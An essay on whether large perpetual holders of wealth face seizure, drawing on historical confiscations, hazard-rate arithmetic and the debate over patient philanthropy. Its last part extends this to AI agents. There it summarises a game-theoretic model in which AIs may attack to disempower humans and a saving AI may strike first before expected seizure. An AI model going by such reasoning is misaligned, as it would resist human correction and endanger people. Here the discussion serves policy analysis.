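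Some laws instead discourage spending. More than a dozen states presume that a charity's managers have failed in their duty if they spend more than about 7% of its assets in a year, and Galle finds that recent laws of this kind slowed foundations' spending. A donor can also avoid the payout rule by using a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The donor deducts the whole gift from taxable income immediately, but the money can stay in the account for decades.

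Even universities in the top bracket pay a much lower rate than rich individuals, who can owe 23.8% on dividends and capital gains, so Congress has reduced a subsidy for growth more than it has penalised growth.

The second reading is closer to the truth. The table shows that the rules for foundations have loosened since 1969, while those for a few dozen universities have tightened. If size drove these rules, they would have tightened for both. Foundations had fifty years to lobby quietly after the scandals of the 1960s faded, and in 2025 they helped defeat a House proposal to tax the largest foundations at 10%.

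Ensign Peak, the Latter-day Saint Church's fund, is legally part of a church, so it has no minimum payout and pays neither the foundation tax nor the university tax. Its growth depends on investment returns, Church members' tithing, and how much the Church decides to spend.

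## Does the risk of seizure rise with size?

Here are the main seizures side by side, with the holder's share of wealth where anyone has estimated it.

| Case | Estimated size | Held for | Trigger | Coalition | Compensation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese monasteries, 845 | 2–4% of farmland | Over 400 years | War costs; a Daoist emperor | Emperor, ministers | None | Began within a year |
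| English monasteries, 1536–40 | Income 1.4 times the crown's | Up to 900 years | Break with the pope | King, gentry, other buyers | Pensions for monks | A few houses, briefly |
| German monasteries, from the 1520s | No overall figure | Centuries | Rulers' conversion | Princes, preachers | Some pensions | Little in Protestant lands |
| French Church, 1789 | 6–10% of land | Up to 1,000 years or more | State debt | Assembly, creditors, buyers | State salaries | None of the land |
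| Spanish Church, charities and towns, from 1798 | No firm figure | Centuries | Wars and debt | Liberals, bondholders, buyers | Bonds or interest for some | Little |
| Mexican Church and villages, 1856–59 | No firm figure | Up to 300 years | Liberal revolt, then civil war | Liberals, tenants, buyers | Mortgages in 1856, none in 1859 | Little |
| Egyptian waqfs, 1812–14 | A fifth of farmland | Centuries | Cost of a new army | Muhammad Ali, his army | Pensions | An eighth of farmland by the 1920s |
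| East India Company, 1858 | £6 million of stock | 258 years | Rebellion in India | Parliament | £200 per £100 of stock | None; dissolved |
| Latter-day Saint Church, 1887 | About $3 million | 40 years | Polygamy | Congress | None | Property returned by 1896 |
| Standard Oil, 1911 | 65% of US refining | 41 years | Antitrust suit | Rivals, press, government | Owners kept all the shares | Owners soon richer |
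| Foreign oil companies, 1970s | Most of the host's oil | Decades | High oil prices | Governments, state oil companies | From nothing to a full price | Little |

No particular size seems to make a holder a target. Wuzong stripped monasteries that held 2% to 4% of China's farmland, while the Song dynasty mostly just charged fees to monasteries that held 17% of the farmland in Fuzhou. Muhammad Ali took a fifth of Egypt's farmland from waqfs, but earlier Ottoman sultans had mostly tolerated waqfs that received 27% of Anatolia's taxes. (Farmland, taxes and refining capacity are different things, so nobody could rank these holders exactly anyway.)

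### Which explanation fits each case?

Fiscal need fits France and Spain best, but also Egypt and the Mexican nationalisation of 1859. Those governments needed money urgently, and endowed land was the largest asset they could seize.

The loss of legitimacy or protection better explains the seizures in England, the German territories and Utah, because the holders' wealth barely changed in the years when their rulers turned against them. Wuzong had both motives. The East India Company lost India because of a rebellion, and the Mexican law of 1856 came out of a revolution whose leaders objected to perpetual ownership at any size.

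That leaves the oil companies. Standard Oil's size clearly helped create its enemies, but its owners kept their money. The foreign companies did lose theirs, but after a jump in the oil price that had little to do with patient accumulation. So none of the eleven cases clearly shows steady growth leading to a seizure that undoes it, as the self-limiting claim describes. The closest matches are two smaller episodes, Emperor Wu's suppression of the northern Chinese monasteries in 574–577 and the levy on the East India Company in 1767.

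In most of these cases, governments chose their victim partly because of its wealth. But we can't learn from this table whether large holders ran a higher risk than small ones, because it includes only holders that governments acted against.

### Forgotten victims and quiet survivors

Suppose a country has 1,000 small monasteries and 10 huge ones, and each faces the same 0.5% risk of seizure every year. After a century, rulers will have seized about 39% of each group, or some 390 small monasteries and 4 huge ones. Chroniclers record all 4 seizures of huge monasteries but only 1 in 100 seizures of small ones, which is also about 4. A historian who knows how many monasteries there were but relies on the chronicles for the seizures will calculate that rulers seized 40% of the huge monasteries and 0.4% of the small ones, and will conclude that size multiplied the risk by a hundred when it had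 no effect.

Leaving out large holders that survive causes the same error, and historians of confiscation have no reason to mention them. In 1546 Henry VIII founded Trinity College, Cambridge, and endowed it with land he had taken from monasteries. Trinity, a perpetual holder like the monasteries, is now the richest college in Cambridge, with an endowment of more than £2 billion, and no government has seized it.

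The United States has many such survivors. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (2021), a law review essay, puts the wealth of American philanthropic institutions at more than a trillion dollars and criticizes the law for encouraging them to save it. The Nation's *How the Rich Can Keep Their Homes, Businesses, Artwork, and Wealth Tax-Free* reports that 28 states now let private trusts last forever, or nearly so. States relaxed their rules to compete for business, and by 2003 those that had done so had attracted an estimated $100 billion. These governments were inviting perpetual holders to grow. Most of the trusts are only a few decades old, though, so their survival is weak evidence about the next three centuries.

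Another bias works in the opposite direction. A holder that grows slowly must survive a long time to become large, so large holders tend to be the ones that were safe to begin with. Suppose half of all monasteries have a strong patron and face a 0.2% risk of seizure each year, while the other half have none and face a 2% risk. After 200 years, 67% of the protected houses survive, but only 2% of the others. Nearly all the old, rich houses will then look very secure, although their size did not protect them.

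A fair test needs a list of holders drawn up before the seizure. The *Valor Ecclesiasticus* of 1535 is one, but Henry VIII closed every monastery on it, so it can only show the order in which they closed. Cantoni and colleagues have a list for Germany, but it does not record how rich each monastery was.

### The argument between Gwern and Trammell

Gwern and Trammell came to this question through charity. Some donors wonder whether to invest their money for a century or more before giving it away, a strategy called patient philanthropy that only works if nobody takes the money first. At a return of 7%, money doubles about every ten years, so $1 million becomes roughly $1 billion in a century. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, concludes that under standard assumptions such donors should usually invest most of what they have.

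Gwern had already attacked the idea in a comment on *A Rational Altruist Punch in the Stomach*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He cited an estimate that 99% of businesses and organisations die within a century, and noted that we know of no surviving endowment from the Greco-Roman world. He also argued that size makes things worse, because fortunes that grow too big "attract predators, become institutionally dysfunctional and corrupt". His examples included the English Church and the Buddhist monasteries of China and Japan. In 1571 the warlord Oda Nobunaga burned the great monastery on Mount Hiei, near Kyoto, whose monks had their own soldiers and had sided with his enemies. Gwern added that a fund as big as a country would be as likely to perish as a country.

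One of Trammell's three replies is that many failed charities were not built to accumulate wealth for centuries, so we can learn little from their failure about a fund that was. Gwern answers that their founders clearly wanted them to last. Donors paid for a mass every year until the Second Coming, and Islamic law didn't allow temporary waqfs. He is right about permanence, but a typical waqf spent its income and stayed about the same size. Waqfs are therefore evidence of how long endowed property can survive, but much weaker evidence of how people react when one endowment keeps growing.

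Only a few founders have tried long-term compounding on purpose. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend to young tradesmen. The last of the money was to be paid out after 200 years. Boston ended up with about $5 million and Philadelphia with a little over $2 million. Trammell counts this as a partial success.

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, was more ambitious. *Let Us Give To Future*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a thousand-year trust of his that Hartwick College was due to receive in 2936, and it quotes a 1961 *New York Times* warning that the money "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure". Pennsylvania's courts later struck down his instructions to accumulate the income. His trusts were still tiny compared with the economy, so the judges were reacting to the size they might one day reach. If judges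 and legislators act on projected growth this early, a holder's expected future wealth could affect its risk of seizure more than its present wealth does. That would support the self-limiting claim, but Holdeen had made his plan easy to notice by writing the dates into it.

Trammell's second reply is that waqfs' failures can be correlated. If conquests that wipe out every waqf in a region happen at random, at an average rate of 0.5% a year, a waqf has a 0.7% chance of lasting a thousand years. If one waqf worth a billion dollars is split into a billion waqfs worth a dollar each, a conquest still takes them all, and someone who counts a billion failures and no survivors will think the chance of survival was below one in a billion.

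Gwern could not see why correlation was relevant, since real waqfs had separate managers, property and purposes, and he thought correlation affects only how confident we should be in the failure rate. But that confidence is the main issue. The Ottoman Empire had about 20,000 waqfs at the end of the 18th century. If each faced an independent risk of 0.5% a year, about 135 should last a thousand years, and finding none would be powerful evidence that the true risk was higher. If one event would destroy them all, at the same yearly risk, we should expect to find none 99.3% of the time, so finding none would be only weak evidence of a higher risk.

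Actual waqfs fell somewhere between failing together and failing independently. Egypt's government ended thousands at once in 1952. But the cash waqfs in Bursa mostly failed one by one, and only about a fifth lasted a century, which implies a failure rate of about 1.6% a year. The absence of surviving Greco-Roman endowments is even less informative, because at a failure rate of 0.5% a year, only about one in 13,000 would last 1,900 years even if they failed independently.

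Trammell pointed out that history is full of pogroms as well as confiscated churches, so being poor is no protection. Gwern thinks the comparison is absurd, because the poor have almost nothing to take. But we want to measure the chance of losing most of what one has, and a family can lose that whether it owns a cottage or a large estate. Still, mobs often attack people for reasons other than money, so Trammell's example shows that poor people can face a high risk, but not whether a rich monastery faces a higher risk than a modest one nearby.

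Trammell is less sure of this than his role in the argument suggests. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about patient philanthropy (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020), he agreed that the risk might grow with a fund's size. But a larger fund could also spend more on avoiding seizure, and he did not know which effect would be stronger. He had heard people cite waqfs as evidence that large endowments attract expropriation, but noted that many small fortunes disappeared in the same upheavals.

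Gwern also mentions Wellington R. Burt, a Michigan lumber baron whose will kept most of his heirs waiting for nearly a century. Nobody seized the estate, but by Gwern's estimate it shrank from about $400 million to $100 million in today's money, even though the American economy grew enormously in those years. This supports his case against long-lived trusts, but it weakens the self-limiting claim, since bad management may keep many fortunes from growing large enough for a ruler to want to seize them.

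### How large is the yearly risk?

The hazard rate is the probability that a holder still intact at the start of a year is seized during that year. The last two columns show that very small differences in this rate matter over centuries.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationwide expropriation, from stock-market history | 0.05% | 95% | 61% |
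| Dickens's figure for all expropriation | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| Trammell's figure for expropriation and value drift | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Gwern's 99% deaths per century, from any cause | 4.6% | 1% | Practically none |

The lowest figure comes from a study of stock markets. Michael Dickens, who writes about how donors should spread their giving over time, used the study in *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate*. Between 1900 and 2018, only two of 23 major countries, Russia and China, confiscated investors' assets nationwide. That is a rate of 0.07% a year if countries are weighted equally, or 0.05% if they are weighted by market size.

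Two events are so few that a true rate anywhere between about 0.01% and 0.27% a year would be consistent with them. Dickens also notes that the sample leaves out some countries that did expropriate, such as Cuba. A count of nationwide confiscations also misses every seizure aimed at a particular group. The Nazi government robbed Germany's Jews of nearly everything they owned while the rest of the market carried on, so Germany counts as a country where no expropriation took place. The same count would miss Henry VIII's seizure of the monasteries' land, because he left most lay landowners alone.

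Dickens tried to allow for this by doubling the rate to 0.1%, though he suspected this was too high. He had no data on seizures from particular groups and assumed they were about as common as national ones. That may be reasonable for an ordinary investor, but the rate could be far too low for an owner who belongs to an unpopular group. A big monastery or endowment is also easier to single out than a random shareholder.

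Trammell reached 0.5% after what he called a cursory look at foundations and other institutions of the past thousand years that were meant to last and had fairly clear aims. They lasted about 200 years on average. But he counted both expropriation and value drift, in which managers abandon the founder's purpose, as failures. Some of his examples were medieval religious orders that took vows of poverty and had palaces two centuries later. Those orders had abandoned their values but grown richer. They count as survivors for the self-limiting claim, so 0.5% is probably too high as an estimate of seizure alone.

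Trammell's figure could also be too low, because institutions that failed early are harder to find. Dickens cites a separate estimate that nations also cease to exist at about 0.5% a year. The agreement makes Trammell's figure look more solid than it is. Countries and endowments can fail for quite different reasons, so it may be a coincidence.

Gwern's figure of a 99% death rate per century works out to 4.6% a year. American non-profits close at a similar rate, around 4%, but most of them are small, depend on raising money every year, and close because they run out of donors rather than because their assets are confiscated.

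Bouchard (2025) would reject most of these numbers. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* and the discussion underneath it, Bouchard distrusts estimates that rest on intuition, and mentions a forecasting exercise in which a small change of wording altered people's answers by a factor of 750,000. That warning fairly applies to Dickens's doubling and Trammell's cursory look. But anyone who endows a trust for three centuries has to assume some rate of seizure, even if only implicitly.

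Uncertainty about the rate also makes long survival more likely than the average rate implies. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. At the average of 0.55%, a holder would have a 0.4% chance of lasting a thousand years. The actual chance is about 18%, because the low rate gives a 37% chance and the high rate gives almost none. Trammell makes a similar point in the interview, arguing that investing keeps much of its expected value because the rate might turn out to be low.

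All four estimates are also seriously limited because each is a single average. We can't use them to tell whether the rate is higher for a holder with 10% of a country's wealth than for one with 0.1%.

### How often would seizures have to happen?

Let *r* be the yearly growth rate of a holder's wealth after spending and tax, and *g* the growth rate of all wealth in the country. Between seizures, the holder's share *s* grows at *r* − *g*. Let *h*(*s*) be the hazard rate at that share, and *L* the fraction of the holder's wealth that a seizure takes. The typical growth rate of the share is then

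*r* − *g* + *h*(*s*) ln(1 − *L*).

The logarithm converts a sudden loss into the growth it wipes out. A holder that loses 90% keeps a tenth, and ln(0.1) is about −2.3. If its wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than the economy, it needs about 115 years to regain its earlier size relative to the economy. Seizures therefore cancel the growth advantage if they come once every 115 years on average, which is a hazard rate of about 0.87% a year.

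| Fraction lost in each seizure | Hazard rate that stops a 2% advantage | Average gap between seizures |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7% | 14 years |
| 50% | 2.9% | 35 years |
| 90% | 0.87% | 115 years |
| 99% | 0.43% | 230 years |

Dickens's constant hazard of 0.1% a year falls far short of this. If each seizure takes 90% of the holder's wealth, that hazard reduces typical growth only from 2% to 1.77% a year. A holder that starts with 0.1% of the country's wealth would have a 74% chance of avoiding seizure for 300 years, after which its share would be about 40%. Even Trammell's 0.5% leaves typical growth of 0.85% a year.

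The same arithmetic is a problem for Gwern's remark about countries. If a huge fund is only as likely to perish as a nation, at 0.5% a year, each disaster must take about 98% of its wealth to cancel a growth advantage of two percentage points a year. A conquest can take everything, but a confiscation that took 90% would not be enough.

If a seizure takes everything, as Henry VIII's did, ln(1 − *L*) is minus infinity and the formula doesn't apply. The holder grows until a seizure wipes it out, which takes 1,000 years on average if the risk is 0.1% a year.

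The formula also assumes that the holder keeps its advantage between seizures, but many holders did not. The number of large monasteries in China grew little in the 250 years before 845, and English monasteries had mostly stopped growing long before Henry VIII. In both places *r* − *g* seems to have fallen to about zero, so something other than confiscation was limiting their growth.

### Typical growth and average growth

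Some holders still become enormous when typical growth is zero. If 1,000 separate countries each had one holder that started with 0.1% of the wealth, had a two-point advantage and faced a constant 0.87% hazard of losing 90% of its wealth, the results after 300 years would look roughly like this.

| Seizures so far | Countries | Holder's share of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 40% |
| One | 192 | 4% |
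| Two | 251 | 0.4% |
| Three | 218 | 0.04% |
| Four or more | 265 | 0.004% or less |

Most holders have less than half a percent, but the average share across all countries is about 3.9%, almost forty times the starting share. The 74 lucky holders account for three-quarters of that average. With a constant hazard, average growth is *r* − *g* − *hL*, which here is still 1.2% a year.

Even though seizures are frequent enough to cancel the typical holder's growth, there is a 7% chance that a single owner ends up with 40% of everything. The people of any one country have more reason to care about that chance than about the average, which would matter to a donor who spreads money over many independent funds.

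The difference between the two rates also answers an objection to Dickens. He ignored partial seizures, such as the 1933 order that made Americans sell their gold to the government, because they do not wipe an owner out. A reader of *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* replied that twice the chance of losing half should be about as bad as losing everything. The reader is right about average wealth, because *hL* is the same in both cases. But a single holder can recover from a seizure only if it has some wealth left.

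### When the risk rises with the holder's share

With a constant hazard rate, a holder's typical growth is the same whether it owns 0.1% or 10% of the country's wealth. If that growth is positive, the holder's share keeps rising until there is nothing left to acquire. If it is negative, the share tends to shrink to nothing. At a hazard rate of exactly 0.87%, typical growth is zero, but nothing pulls the holder back towards any particular share, so the gap between lucky and unlucky holders keeps widening.

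A self-limiting equilibrium requires a hazard rate that is low for small holders and high for large ones. Suppose the rate is 0.1% for a tiny holder and rises by 0.1 percentage points for every 1% of the country's wealth the holder owns, while the other numbers stay the same.

| Share of wealth | Hazard rate | Typical growth of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | +1.5% |
| 5% | 0.6% | +0.6% |
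| 7.7% | 0.87% | 0 |
| 10% | 1.1% | −0.5% |
| 20% | 2.1% | −2.8% |

The holder tends to grow below 7.7% and shrink above it, which is the self-limiting claim in mathematical form. The same would happen if larger holders lost a bigger fraction in each seizure. Growth could also stop if returns fell with size, but then seizure would not be the cause.

The holder climbs for decades, loses nine-tenths in one year and starts again, rather than settling at 7.7%. A holder that has just fallen from 7.7% to 0.77% has a 32% chance of reaching 20% before the next seizure, and a 12% chance of reaching 40%. So even a hazard that rises quite steeply with size does not reliably limit the holder's growth.

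If a holder can buy protection faster than it makes enemies as it grows, its risk of seizure falls with size. Suppose the annual risk is 2% for a holder with 1% of the wealth and 0.2% for one with 10%. The small holder's share typically shrinks by 2.6% a year, while the large one's grows by 1.5%. The threshold for growth lies somewhere between those sizes, and a holder that passes it through luck or a good patron is likely to keep growing. Regular seizures would then remove its smaller competitors but rarely affect it.

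### Did larger holders lose more?

Comparisons within the same crisis give little sign that larger institutions faced a higher risk of seizure. Wuzong and Henry VIII both began with the small religious houses, and the French and Spanish laws applied to Church land regardless of how much each owner had. The large houses often lost everything in the end, but so did the small ones.

Some governments did target larger holdings. Six Mamluk sultans tried to confiscate major waqfs, about one attempt every 42 years. Judges mostly stopped them, but the attempts would have been a severe check if they had succeeded. Congress let the Latter-day Saint Church own land up to a fixed value and took only the excess. The American tax on university endowments also rises with wealth, but even the top rate slows an endowment's growth only a little.

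The risk may depend on how much all perpetual holders own together, although the timing of the French seizure counts against this. If it does, the size of the whole Church would put even small monasteries at risk, and comparing large and small houses would miss the effect. If the combined share replaces *s* in the model, the class as a whole limits itself even though no single holder does.

None of this evidence extends to a holder with half of a country's wealth. In the interview, Lempel worried that past examples would be a poor guide if patient investors came to control a decent share of the economy, because society would react strongly. Trammell agreed this was a risk and mentioned a failed proposal to make British charitable trusts pay out 5% a year, which might do better if such trusts were much larger. In 2021 two American senators introduced a bill to speed up payouts from donor-advised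 funds, which held almost $150 billion, but Congress did not pass it. Bouchard guesses that even a country like England would almost certainly ban patient philanthropy if foundations used it to gather as much wealth as the compound-interest calculations imply.

A foundation that owned 40% of England would plausibly face a higher risk of seizure. But that risk can stop a holder only if it rises while the holder's opponents are still stronger. At the sizes for which we have records, a holder's standing with the ruler seems to have mattered more than the share of the country it owned.

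## Whether humans could seize or tax wealth held by AI agents

Unlike the monasteries whose land was confiscated, AI agents own nothing. Salib and Goldstein (2026) explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a *Virginia Law Review* article, that under current law an AI system has no rights or duties of its own and is the property of whoever creates it, like other software. We therefore need to establish who owns the wealth an AI agent holds before asking whether humans would seize it.

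### Who owns what an AI agent earns

If an agent makes $1 million by trading shares, the money sits in an account that belongs to a person or a company. That owner can spend the money and can copy, retrain or delete the agent. Nobody has to honour a contract with the agent itself. Because the owner already controls the account, taking the money requires none of the acts of Parliament, pensions and hangings that Henry VIII needed to get the monasteries' wealth.

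In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot built by Andy Ayrey. Admirers also sent it crypto tokens that were soon worth over a million dollars. People called the chatbot the first AI millionaire, although Ayrey controlled the wallet.

In the United States, Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022 and Utah did the same in 2024, while North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but by 2020 it opposed the idea.

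The law professor Shawn Bayern has proposed a way around such rules. A founder sets up a limited liability company, writes its operating agreement so that software makes every decision, and then resigns as the last member. But many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days.

The nearest precedent may be the *peculium* of Roman law, a fund that a slave managed and sometimes used to run a business. It legally belonged to the master, who could take it back at any time, but an outsider who took it was robbing the master. An AI agent's earnings today likewise belong to its human or corporate owner. The agent can't stop its owner from taking them, but the owner's rights protect them from everyone else. If an American government takes them, for example, the Constitution entitles the owner to compensation.

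### The case that the old check would work

If a legislature let AI agents own property, the agents would look like easy targets. They would have no votes and, at first, few allies. Their wealth would depend on data centres and power plants, which, like abbeys, are hard to hide or move.

In *Liberalism Forever*, a later defence of markets and democracy, Goldstein and Salib consider a world in which one private company owns all AI labour. They think it would be "politically easy to expropriate that company and redistribute broadly". They base this on selectorate theory, a model of how leaders keep power by rewarding the people whose support they need. In a democracy, leaders need the support of about half the voters.

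Suppose a country has 100 million voters and an AI company with 10,000 shareholders that earns $1 trillion a year. A government that takes half the earnings can give every voter $5,000 a year and lose at most 10,000 votes, or none if the AI agents own themselves.

Seizure is less certain than this suggests, because the same arithmetic applied to many of the holders in earlier sections, and they kept their property for centuries. Few people could vote then, but a king could still gain more supporters than he lost by handing out abbey land, as the House of Commons had worked out by 1410. Votes are also only one kind of support, and a rich company can offer others by paying for campaigns and employing people in politically important districts. Goldstein and Salib also accept that seizing it would slow economic growth.

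The physical assets are also less worth seizing than land, because they lose value quickly. Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites an estimate that the chips used for AI lose 30% of their value each year. At that rate, a confiscated data centre's chips would be worth about a third of their original value after three years and about a sixth after five. By contrast, gentry who bought abbey land from Henry VIII could leave it to their grandchildren. A government that seized a data centre would have to keep buying replacement chips, probably from suppliers that had just seen it seize a customer's property.

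### Public anger at AI companies

People have begun to organise against the AI industry. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a huge data centre, and St. Charles, Missouri, paused applications for new ones for a year. Opponents worried mainly about water and electricity.

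Some proposals would give the public a share of the wealth. In 2021 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, suggested that large companies give shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year to a fund owned by all American adults. If the fund never sold any, it would own half of each company after about 27 years. That would transfer as much as many confiscations did, but slowly enough for the companies to keep investing.

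All of this is aimed at companies that humans own. A resident who objects to a data centre's water use would probably object just as much if an AI owned it, but we can't tell from this how people would react to a rich AI agent. The personhood laws in Idaho and Utah are more relevant because they stop AI agents from owning anything, and legislators passed them before any agent had a fortune worth taking. Pennsylvania's courts acted almost as early against Jonathan Holdeen's thousand-year trusts.

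### A game between humans and AIs

Salib and Goldstein want the law to give AI agents property rights instead, to keep humans safe. They are concerned with moderately powerful AIs, which humans can't reliably control but could still defeat in a fight. These AIs plan ahead, and their goals partly conflict with ours.

Their model treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Each can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely, while AIs attack by permanently disempowering humans.

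| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. If the AIs leave humans alone, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. Humans therefore do better by attacking, whatever the AIs do, and the AIs face the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

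Giving AIs a right not to be deleted may not help, because humans would give something up and get little in return. If humans exploit the AIs but leave them 1,500 of the 5,000 that a one-sided attack yields, the AIs prefer obeying to fighting, which would get them only 1,000. Humans still keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get in peace. But if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999, no such bargain exists, because humans can't give the AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. Even where a bargain is possible, the AIs would have reason to doubt that humans would long honour a promise that required them to give something up.

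Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, which companies already have. An AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Each side's payoff rises by 3 from a trade like this, and a court can enforce the trade because the stakes are small.

Each trade earns a player only 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the players can trade repeatedly, whereas a successful attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001. If both expect to go on trading for that long, neither gains by attacking. Peace still isn't guaranteed, because a player who expects an attack should strike first, even when both would be better off trading.

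The trade also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and that does every job better than we can. If it is short of chips, it may still pay humans to look after its servers, because doing the maintenance itself would use computing time it could spend finding primes. But if it is short of energy, the argument fails, since humans need energy too and the AI would do better to take ours.

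### How patient the players have to be

The figure of 1,667 trades assumes that a gain in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would, in general, only mean that the players need more trades. But with their numbers, if each round counts for a fraction *d* less than the one before, endless trade is worth 3/*d*. That exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06%. At any higher discount, no number of trades is enough.

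| Time between trades | Highest yearly discount rate at which trade beats attack |
|---|---|
| A day | 24% |
| A week | 3.2% |
| A month | 0.7% |
| A year | 0.06% |

Trade would keep most people peaceful if it happened daily, but almost nobody if it happened yearly. A larger gain from each trade would relax the limits in proportion. Politicians may be much less patient than the public, because a minister who expects to lose office in two years will not be there to enjoy the later gains. Henry VIII was paying for wars when he sold the abbeys for a lump sum, giving up rents that would have lasted for centuries.

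### Could humans vote to take the money?

Humans would write the laws that gave AIs property, so they could also repeal them. Once AI agents had grown rich, a legislature might confiscate their wealth. Salib and Goldstein reply that confiscation would end trade worth more than the wealth seized, and that AIs expecting it would have reason to attack.

A parliament could also leave the rights in place and tax AIs so heavily that the rights became worthless. The two writers note that foreign companies and immigrants, like AIs, often can't vote, yet few governments tax them that heavily, because such taxes would destroy the gains from dealing with them.

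The foreign oil companies don't fit this reply well. They had contracts, no votes and a great deal to offer, yet many governments took their fields in the 1970s. Salib and Goldstein are probably right about ordinary years, but most of the historical seizures happened in unusual ones.

The model also leaves out the accumulation of wealth. The payoff for attacking stays at 5,000 however long the players have traded, so a rich AI is no more tempting a target than a poor one. Suppose instead that trade earns each side 3 a year, the AIs save all of their share, and humans discount the future by 5% a year. All future trade is then worth 60 to humans. After 20 years the AIs' savings also reach 60, even without interest, and from then on humans gain more by taking the savings than by continuing to trade. Growth itself creates the motive for seizure in this example, as the self-limiting claim says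 it does.

The result depends heavily on how fast the trade grows. If its value rises by 4% a year, future trade is worth 300 at the start, and savings that earn no interest never catch up. Savings that earn 5% a year catch up only after about 70 years. An AI that spent its earnings, as most waqfs did, would never become such a target. One that kept saving could foresee the year humans would turn on it and might act first, which makes seizure a far more dangerous check on AI agents than it was on monks.

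Treating humans as a single player hides a further weakness, which is that some people can gain from a seizure that harms the rest. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took everything its victims owned. This damaged Portugal's trade so badly that foreigners became wary of lending to Portuguese merchants. The Inquisition kept the money even though the country as a whole lost. A finance ministry could likewise gain by confiscating an AI's savings, even if hospitals then lost the AI as their supplier of medicines.

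Salib and Goldstein do expect humans to override AI rights in one situation, after AIs have done something frightening, such as trying and failing to seize power. They think people would quickly agree that sharing the world with AIs was no longer safe. The AIs would then lose their property because people feared them, regardless of how much they owned. That is more like the loss of legitimacy that preceded many of the church seizures than a reaction to wealth.

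They also suggest duties to go with the rights. AIs might have to record how they use computing power, and the law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. The ban on political spending would matter most for seizure, because rich holders have so often bought protection. Property helps with enforcement here, since an AI with savings has something to lose if it breaks the rules. (A fine means nothing to an AI that already expects deletion.)

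### Why automation removes an economic brake

Rich democracies now restrain large fortunes mostly by taxing them. Trammell and Patel argue that these taxes will need to be far higher once machines can do all work, because a constraint that now slows the concentration of income will no longer hold.

Rising wages limit how much capital accumulation widens inequality. A third hammer is of little use to a worker with two hands, so as the rich accumulate more hammers, each one earns them less. Workers meanwhile become more valuable because they have more tools to use. By this account, capital's share of income in rich countries has long stayed between about 20% and 40% despite enormous investment. For this reason, Trammell and Patel think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed in 2013 that capital accumulation had always tended to widen inequality.

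A robot that can use its own hammer breaks this link. Adding more robots no longer makes human workers scarce, and the share of income that goes to the owners of capital rises towards 100%. Income then becomes at least as unequal as wealth. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, American income before redistribution is at 0.42 and wealth is at 0.75. Ownership of shares in listed companies is probably well over 0.9. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

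After that, whoever saves most keeps pulling ahead. In an invented economy where capital earns 30% a year and owners spend a third of their income on average, total wealth grows by 20% a year. A foundation that pays out 5% of its assets each year grows by 25%. Its share of all wealth rises from 0.1% to 5% in about 96 years, compared with 198 years for the holder with a two-point advantage in the first section. The American payout rule would barely slow it, but a tax of one-sixth of its income would cancel its advantage.

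Trammell and Patel write mainly about human heirs and trusts, but their argument would fit an AI agent better. They think spendthrift heirs are the main thing that would still break up fortunes, and an AI has no heirs. An AI may also be able to commit itself to saving more easily than a person can.

### Taxing an owner that never dies

Trammell and Patel call a global, highly progressive tax on capital "essentially the only way" to stop extreme inequality, unless the rich become far more generous. They particularly favour taxing large inheritances, because people save less for their heirs than for themselves, so a tax at death discourages saving less than a tax during life would.

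A tax collected at death would never reach an AI agent. Medieval kings had the same complaint about monasteries. One remedy is to tax such owners at regular intervals, as Britain does when it charges many family trusts up to 6% of their assets every ten years. That is at most about 0.6% a year, less than a third of what would be needed to offset a two-point advantage in annual growth.

A minimum spending rule, which Trammell and Patel also discuss, would be hard to apply to an AI. They point out that people could avoid the rule by "spending" on things that are really investments, such as research. If an AI bought a million hours of computing time, a tax inspector could hardly tell whether it was enjoying itself, if that means anything for an AI, or building a better version of itself.

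Any tax on capital would also do more economic damage than it does now. If growth comes entirely from reinvested capital, a tax that reduces saving permanently lowers the growth rate. However, governments would no longer need to leave people most of their earnings to encourage them to work. Trammell and Patel also expect redistribution to become easier because people see inequality from capital, especially inherited capital, as less just than inequality from work. People would probably see an AI's fortune as even less deserved.

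### When the money can leave

A tax on capital has to be global because capital moves more easily than people do. Owners can't move a data centre, but they can build the next one elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries. When one country raises its taxes, the investor puts all new money into the other. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At a 100% return, this takes less than a year.

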